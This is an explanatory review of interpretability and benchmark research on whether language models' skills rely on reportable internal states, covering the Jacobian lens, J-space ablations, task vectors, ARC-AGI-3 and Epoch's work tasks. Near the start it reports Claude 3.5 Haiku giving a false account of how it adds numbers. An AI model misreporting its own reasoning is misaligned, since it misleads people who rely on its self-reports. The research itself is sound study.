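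The choice of tasks also favours tidy explanations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then their graphs captured a small part of what the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that models do consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. Addition and line breaking also have exact answers that a short program can calculate, so researchers knew which quantities to look for, which they would not know for a skill such as humour.

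## Whether automatic and reportable processing separate inside the model

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, which it apparently had not done. An attribution graph can reveal a mismatch like this for one sum, but it does not show which internal states the model could put into words, so we cannot use it to distinguish automatic processing from silent steps that the model could name.

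In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding such states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues looked in Claude models for states that make the model more likely to say particular words, then tested what else the model uses those states for. They compare the result to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain, but the experiments are relevant to skill whether or not that comparison holds. Anthropic also published assessments it had invited from outside experts, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

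### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model would be more likely to output if an activation in one of its middle layers were slightly stronger.

A change to one number in a middle layer, at one position in the text, passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers that come out of the last layer, both at that position and, through attention, at later ones. If the change is very small, its effect is proportional to its size. A Jacobian matrix is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when each number in the middle layer does.

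The researchers calculated these effects in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and took the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all passages and all positions t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J_ℓ. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, the researchers compute:

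lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying the activation by J_ℓ gives its average effect on the last layer. "Norm" rescales the result, the model's own table W_U converts it into a score for every token, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. These proportions rank the whole vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say each token, immediately or later.

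Averaging over many passages separates the model's general tendency to say a word from whatever it is doing with the concept in a particular passage. For example, strengthening an internal state for "spider" would make "eight" more likely in a question about how many legs an animal has, but not in most other passages. It would still tend to make "spider" more likely in those passages, so the average links the state to "spider" and not to "eight".

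An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to the middle layers without the conversion. It works well in late layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question about Mars whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early layers on and mostly missed the intermediate concept, Mars. The researchers compared all three methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the Jacobian lens found the most concepts on every set.

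### The J-space and how to edit it

At each layer, the lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations they can produce by mixing only a few of the vectors, usually no more than 25, with none subtracted.

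Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. Its J-space component, the mixture closest to it, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. The J-space has little recognisable content in roughly the first third of the layers and mainly contains the next token in the last few, so the interesting content is in the layers between. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a broadly similar division between early and late layers in an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

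Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the J-space after Claude had read just a few. The J-space seems to have represented the category through its members.

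To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers exchange it for another. For "spider" and "ant", they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the activation h contains:

c = V†h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V†, the pseudoinverse of V, recovers the two amounts even when the vectors overlap, and σ swaps them. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the formula subtracts 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

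A control experiment tested whether the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space affected Claude's answers as much as the part inside it. The researchers asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had already extracted a representation of each concept without using the lens and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

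The states were found by their effect on words, so it is not very surprising that they control which words Claude says. The more informative experiments use tasks where the word is relevant but Claude never says it, and tasks where Claude might be expected to use the concept but does not.

### Spanish, French and a full line

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that did not name its language. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave the model several tasks.

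| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. If Claude had relied on the label, which had been swapped to "French", it should have found nothing odd. Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question matched the swapped label almost every time, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all the tasks. A concept can therefore be present in reportable form while the model does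 the task without using it.

The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude could still use the Spanish words of the passage when it continued the text. It had the same words available when it answered "French", so the tasks differ in what they depend on. But the experiment does not rule out that the label played a part while Claude was reading the passage.

A second experiment used line breaking, a task for which models keep an internal character count. In one passage, Claude broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, Claude answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote a number.

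The researchers then swapped numbers in the forties for the corresponding numbers in the sixties at every position. The reported length changed to "65", close to the 66 that an exact swap would give, and the first letter changed to "S". The line still broke in the same place. The results were similar across eleven passages.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping two concepts changes very little when neither is present, and the numbers were absent from the J-space while Claude was breaking lines. The Spanish experiment does not have this problem, since the label was present and the swap changed other answers. But only the line-breaking experiment covered every position. Together, the two experiments support automatic processing better than either does alone.

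Grammar shows the same pattern. Claude correctly continued one text with the adjective "unacceptable", although no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-space. When the researchers first asked what part of speech would come next, such words appeared while Claude was reading the same text. Claude also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", whether or not the question made it represent the dialect by name. Ayliff's students could similarly correct a sentence without stating the rule, and could say more when asked in the right way.

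Conversely, Claude can apparently take up a label without changing how it represents the code itself. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much more prominent in the J-space, but the output of a probe trained to recognise real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed.

### Steps the model never writes

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal without naming it. The lens showed "spider" in Claude's middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

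The researchers repeated this with 50 two-hop questions. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, since an arbitrary disturbance would seldom produce that answer. The other 30% to 46% of trials remain unexplained. The model may have used a route outside the J-space, or the J-lens vector may have captured its representation of the concept poorly.

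Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers a simpler explanation in the external commentary. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the need for a capital city and arrive at Paris in a single step, without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would then work only because it also changed part of "Paris".

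If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at about the same depth. In the original experiments, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used that concept to find the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in his replication.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space component of the intermediate concept's representation mattered more than the rest. They derived the representation from other prompts that implied the same concept, without using the lens. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented that swap from affecting the J-space. The J-space component accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the representation's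 variance.

Arithmetic can involve more than one silent step. To complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model has to add 4 and 17, double the result and then add 7. In Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% later, and 49 only near the end. This is the order one would expect from a person doing the sum in their head. The researchers report that activation patching found the same depths important for the calculation.

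The lens shows the results of these steps, not how the model gets from one to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel pathways for adding 36 and 59 could run between two such results without becoming reportable. A single sum may therefore combine reportable intermediate results with automatic steps between them. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the paper, draw a similar link to Claude's false account of how it adds, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

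Planning a rhyme also uses the J-space. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and Claude ended the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", Claude wrote "morning light" instead. The planned word also affected the word before it, as "rabbit" did in the earlier poem. Rhyming and line breaking both require Claude to look beyond the next word, but only rhyming seems to depend on something Claude could report.

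### One concept, many uses

If a concept in the J-space is generally available, swapping it for another should change the answers to many kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tested sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps for each.

The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, less often for months, rarely for animals and never for number words at normal strength. The spider example therefore involves a category where swaps often failed in this test, although here the prompt named the animal, so the model did not have to infer it.

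Swaps failed most often when the concept was only weakly present in the J-space. For number words, the researchers suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the words' J-lens vectors. The line-length experiment shows that number swaps can work when Claude has to report a count or use it to answer a further question. The lens can therefore sometimes capture numbers, but a failed swap is poor evidence that a calculation is automatic.

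### What fails without the J-space

The researchers also removed whatever was most prominent in the J-space, rather than swapping particular concepts. At each position, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They did this over narrower and wider ranges of layers, and exempted the ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply stopping Claude from saying its answer.

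The strongest version reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from near perfect to near zero, but it changed most next-token predictions in ordinary text much less. The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference.

| Result under heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a supplied text, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, judging whether a text is positive or negative, picking the odd one out |
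| Well below Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translating, summarising, writing sonnets |

The remaining two tasks both used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude did much worse when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that the written steps did the job of the J-space by holding intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to hold internally. This fits the idea of written reasoning as working memory and makes it more specific. A reportable intermediate result can be held inside the model or on the page, and writing it down makes the model rely less on the internal copy.

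Without the J-space, Claude could still answer exam questions and pick the odd one out, which can take some thought, but it did badly on trivia questions, many of which ask for a single fact. One difference is that the exam questions listed the possible answers, whereas Claude had to produce its own answers to the trivia questions. Anthropic simplifies these results in its shorter account of the research, where it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" but could still recall simple facts.

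The method may also have exaggerated how much more open-ended writing suffered than choosing or classifying. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects only the next word, but a summary or a sonnet also depends on later words, and the lens is designed to find states that lead to those words. Removing those states could disrupt the planned wording as well as the reasoning.

The changes in ordinary text reveal more about skill. In one passage, the right continuation depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In another, it depended on whether an imaging technique appeared as a medical test or as a topic in physics. With its J-space removed, Claude still wrote fluently, but its predictions suited texts in general rather than the particular passage, and no longer reflected what kind of text it was continuing.

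### Why automatic does not mean skilled

Someone who shares Dreyfus's view of skill as acting well without deliberating might expect to find it outside the J-space. Claude's fluent Spanish and correct line breaks fit that expectation, since Claude produces both without using the relevant label.

Skill, unlike drill, involves adjusting to circumstances, and much of Claude's adjustment depends on the J-space. To continue a clinical paper or a historical speech well, Claude has to recognise what sort of text it is, and the internal states that represent this are often ones it could put into words. Without those states, it falls back on what is usually right, like someone who has practised a routine but does not notice when the situation calls for something else.

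In a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two students found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" became prominent when the model read ambiguous sentences. They have preliminary evidence that these states help the model work out what such a sentence means. Noticing ambiguity is a good example of adjusting to circumstances, and here it seems to have a reportable form.

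Claude also uses reportable states to hold back an obvious response. The researchers gave it sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the J-space's earlier layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say it under both instructions.

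Dehaene and Naccache had suggested several tests of this kind, and in their commentary they mention a preliminary result from another. Claude saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space impaired its predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If this result holds up, links between neighbouring words can be automatic, while links across a gap need something the model can keep available.

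Context-sensitive skill is therefore different from automatic processing, though the two can occur together. In line breaking, which is automatic, Claude adjusts to context by inferring the width from earlier lines. Claude also adjusts to context when it writes the next sentence of an unfamiliar document, but this often depends on reportable representations.

Dreyfus could reply that a reportable concept is not a rule. A driver who senses that the car is going too fast for a wet bend can say "too fast", but may not know how they could tell or why they eased off by that amount. Nanda similarly notes that the lens finds the variables a model stores but shows little about how the model computes them. The evidence counts against treating skill as whatever the model cannot report. It does not settle whether any short set of rules describes how Claude recognises a clinical paper or how it then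 chooses the next word.

### What the lens can miss

The lens works only for concepts named by a single token. In one transcript about blackmail, it showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. The researchers built another version for whole words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. With this version, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens could not do. It sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

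A list of words also does not show how the words fit together. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" involve the same concepts in different roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records such roles. It reports that the lens reveals what the model would say about who did what, but not how the model links concepts to roles. The model might store those links outside the J-space, or in a form that a list of separate tokens cannot show.

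The average behind the lens may be uneven as well. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the effects in it are concentrated at the same position in the text or at a few particular positions. The lens may therefore be better at finding some kinds of reportable state than others. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) also reports that a concept can be most visible in different layers depending on the measure used, with a gap of about fifteen layers in one comparison.

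Nanda replicated the core findings and accepts that models have an internal working memory of some kind. He is less sure about the details of its structure, and expects the J-lens vectors to be noisy approximations. Removing a vector may therefore leave part of the concept behind and disturb something unrelated. If the model can still do a task after the ablation, it could be using what remains of the concept, and if it fails, the unrelated disturbance could be the cause.

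*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) addresses part of this worry with experiments on other models. After the experimenters removed a concept mentioned in the prompt, a Qwen model kept its original answer in 72% of cases, and two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, did so in 71% and 61%. When the removed direction belonged to an unrelated word, the models kept every answer, so the effect did depend on the concept. But removing the concept only during Ouro's second pass through its layers changed nothing. Later passes worked the concept out again, so a model can evidently rebuild a reportable state after it has been erased.

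In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, question whether reportable states belong to one system. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But some of these might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, through separate mechanisms. The lens selects states for their influence on words, so it would find such states whether they belong to one system or several.

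Some evidence suggests shared machinery. The researchers identified a group of attention heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, that seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. They then added a concept such as "lightning" to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. Claude reported the right concept 54% of the time, but only 9% with these heads disabled. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues still find this inconclusive, because the heads were chosen by their average performance and may each carry only part of what is in the J-space.

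The boundary between automatic and reportable processing also depends partly on how "automatic" is defined. The researchers suggest that one could call a task automatic simply because a model can do it without the J-space. By that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space. They chose tasks where the distinction seemed clear beforehand, and say they cannot yet predict which side an arbitrary task will fall on. A firmer test would have people classify many new tasks as automatic or flexible before the ablation, then compare their predictions with the results.

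## Whether the skill adjusts to new situations

When researchers removed Claude's J-space, it still wrote fluently, but its predictions no longer fit the particular passage. Other researchers have tested how well models adapt to particular situations, using one-word puzzles, unfamiliar games and the daily work of a research institute. In most of these tests the models could write out their reasoning, so a good score may come from skill, from the written steps or from both.

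### Working out the task from examples

Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can write "Yellow" without being told that the task is to name colours. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model's earlier layers turn the examples into a "task vector", a list of numbers that represents the task, and that the later layers then apply the task to "Corn".

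To test this, they ran a model on the same examples followed by a different word, "Plum", and copied its activations at the last arrow from one of the middle layers. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the copied activations at the arrow in the same layer. These activations contained nothing about corn, and the later layers had no access to the examples, so a correct answer of "Yellow" had to depend on the task information in the copied activations. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the models kept 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy. Without the copied activations or the examples, they were right only 10% to 20% of the time.

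When the vector and the examples conflicted, the model usually followed the vector. In one test, the examples paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for capitalising letters. The model wrote the capital 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to a small number of attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and then restored the usual output of one head at a time:

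effect of a head = P(right answer, with its usual output restored) − P(right answer, without it)

Summing the usual outputs of the ten most effective heads in GPT-J gave a function vector. With this vector and no examples, GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The larger Llama 2 70B went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vectors had little effect in late layers, which suggests that they start a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than supplying the answer.

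A function vector can also override a model's context. With the vector for opposites inserted, GPT-J completed "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an opposite of x 53% of the time.

Later work has extended these findings without fully explaining them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that models can carry out several such tasks at once. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the task vectors that also form in small transformers trained from scratch. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector may be a weighted mixture of the model's representations of the examples, which would make it more like a blended example than a rule.

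The models in these experiments wrote no reasoning, so the result cannot depend on written steps. A task vector encodes which of its abilities a model applies, and Ryle's weak chess player failed at this kind of selection. But the models could already do the tasks, and each task had an obvious description. Some of the vectors may even be reportable. When Hendel and colleagues decoded the French-translation vector into words, the results included "English" and "translate", which had not appeared in the prompt.

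### Explaining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person understands the concept. If models can go wrong in ways that people do not, the same definition is weaker evidence that a model understands it. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

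Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers measured how often it failed to recognise examples of the concept, write its own, or edit one so that it did or did not fit.

| Model | Recognising | Writing | Editing |
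|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models got a little over a quarter of the questions on recognising examples wrong, although their overall score was 0.55. The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would be right half the time, would score 1.

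Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that a definition alone is a poor test, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the concept. When they counted only cases where a model had also classified several examples correctly, its performance on further examples improved modestly. They also considered whether people would fail the same tasks, and responded with a set of mistakes that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make.

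That is not enough to show that the gap is unique to models. Ryle's foreign scholar had the same gap, and a psychology student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well miss it in a stranger's account of an argument. The poem is better evidence of a difference, because people who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always find a rhyme.

The researchers also had models write an example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance-level agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Written reasoning may have helped, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.09.

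Comparing R1 with V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, gives no clear answer either. R1 was somewhat better at recognising examples, about the same at writing them and worse at editing them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The study does show that a model can state a rule and still fail to apply it, as people can.

### Calculating one choice and making another

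Being able to state the right choice in a particular case doesn't guarantee making it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a game with several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. A player has 50 presses to earn the largest total, so it has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one found so far.

Suppose that green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, while nobody has pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score:

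score = average reward so far + a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed the button

UCB would press yellow, because it might be better than red.

Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, the model chose the greedy button in 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the right one in only 21%.

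A greedy choice can be reasonable in a game this short. With 20 buttons, the larger models lost less than UCB over 50 presses because UCB was still exploring. But the model had instructions to follow UCB, so its greedy choice was still a failure to act on its own calculation.

The study also compares the same models with and without written reasoning, which most tests do not do. With ten buttons, Gemma2 9B and 27B tried about 65% of them when they reasoned in writing, and the 2B version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25%. Reinforcement learning did not remove the difference. A 2B model trained this way without written reasoning barely matched one that reasoned in writing but had no reinforcement learning.

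Training on an expert's play did remove it. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, and it did about as well as UCB whether or not the games came with written reasoning. The model evidently did not need written steps to play well, although they helped when it had to learn how to play on its own.

This is close to what Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected of networks that learn from examples. But a one-line rule describes how the expert plays, so the result does not support the view that no rule captures the skill. The models are also small, and Schmied and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

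### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that tests whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing games. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

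ARC-AGI-3 scores players on how many actions they need compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Only actions in the game count, so the score measures how much experience a system needs to adapt. A model can compensate for a lack of quick intuition by reasoning at length between moves.

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while people could solve every game. That contrast somewhat exaggerates the gap, since the average person does not get a perfect score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

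AI systems improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, again with an adapted setup. That model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

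Astra also played efficiently. In the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning setting, it beat 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

Memorising these particular games is unlikely to explain the results, because ARC Prize does not publish them. Developers may still have trained models on similar games. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched each number to the right colour in its reasoning, although the prompt had not explained the code. ARC-AGI-3 is also a limited test of how well models adjust, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

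Those rules affect what kind of ability the score reflects. Astra wrote itself notes in an improvised shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of moves. In another setup, where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle combat and patrolling guards. Unlike Dreyfus's experts, Astra adjusted at least partly by working out the games' rules and writing them down.

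### What reasoning and the test setup contribute

The standard setup keeps any notes the model writes but not its private reasoning. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI found that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. Under the official conditions, the model had to work out each game afresh at every move, because it could see its past actions and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also could no longer see its earliest actions as the history grew. OpenAI did not give a separate score for each change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that testing every model under the same conditions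 makes the comparison fair.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the adapted setup, reasoning effort made little difference. But the "none" setting applies only to private reasoning. Astra may still have written notes or other visible text, and ARC Prize does not report how much, so the result does not show that Astra can master unfamiliar games without written reasoning. On the standard setup, the runs at "none" cost almost $50,000, compared with about $26,000 at maximum effort, though some of that may have paid for extra moves.

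The "none" row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If Astra did little private reasoning at that setting, it had little reasoning to preserve between moves, yet the adapted setup still raised its score by more than 61 points. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from a better record of the game. Even a skilled person would play badly if they forgot most of each game between moves.

On the standard setup, more effort generally helped, but Astra did worse with low effort than with none. This may be because brief private reasoning replaced some of the notes Astra would otherwise have kept, though the scores alone cannot show that.

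### The same question asked again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on a range of performances, as Ryle would have advised. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

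The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this fall is simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions also make failures on easy tasks look more common than they are, because Kelly and colleagues based each group on a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Still, the best models succeeded at least once on every group, so they had the basic ability but didn't use it reliably.

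About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. A model that misperceives which mugs are steaming can reason carefully and still count the wrong ones. The weak point seems to be the forward pass that the written steps depend on, so these errors are evidence that the skill is missing.

### Judgement at work

Real work requires people to decide what matters, which they usually don't have to do in puzzles and exams. The research institute Epoch AI tested whether models could do this by giving them tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the best models had to gather context and use tools much as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of Epoch's criteria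 on average.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

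The models' weaknesses were largely in judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Unlike Ryle's skilled person, they often left their lapses uncorrected, even with no limit on how much reasoning they could write.

Epoch's standard is demanding and particular to one organisation. Its employees wrote the criteria and presumably share expectations that an outsider would have to guess, so a capable new recruit might also fall short at first, as we would expect from Collins and Thorne's argument about conversation. But this would not easily explain why a model prefers its own weaker work when it has a better example to compare it with.

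### The missing comparison

Astra used written reasoning both in the unfamiliar games where it succeeded and in Epoch's tasks, where it showed weaknesses, so neither result separates the effect of the reasoning from that of any skill it has. The task-vector experiments avoid this problem by leaving out written reasoning, but they use tasks that models already know. Schmied and colleagues varied the written reasoning, but in a simple game with small models.

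A better experiment would test one model on a set of new games under three conditions, with the same record of past screens and actions in each. In the first, the model would choose each action immediately, without notes or private reasoning. In the second, it would first write meaningless filler, to check whether the extra computation alone was enough. In the third, it would reason in writing as usual. If the immediate choices were nearly as good as the reasoned ones, the ability to adapt would not depend on written steps.

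The experiment should also separate learning a game from playing it. The model could reason in writing on the early levels, then play the later ones without writing or seeing its notes. It would still have the same record of what had happened. Since later levels combine earlier lessons in new ways, repeating an old sequence of moves would not work. A model that still played well would resemble Dreyfus's practised driver, unless its activations showed that it was still working through the steps silently.

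Researchers could test whether the model merely follows its notes by changing one to say that a key moves an object left when it actually moves it right. A model that depended on its written rules would keep making the wrong move, while a more skilled one would see what happened on the screen and correct the note. Outsiders cannot run the whole experiment on Astra because OpenAI does not let them see or edit its private reasoning.

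## Where the distinction breaks down for systems trained on text

Taking away a model's notes during a game would show how much it relies on them. Whatever the result, Ryle's regress implies that written steps cannot explain everything the model does, because something has to choose and write each step. Language models also differ from the people Ryle had in mind because they act only by producing text.

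### Ryle's regress

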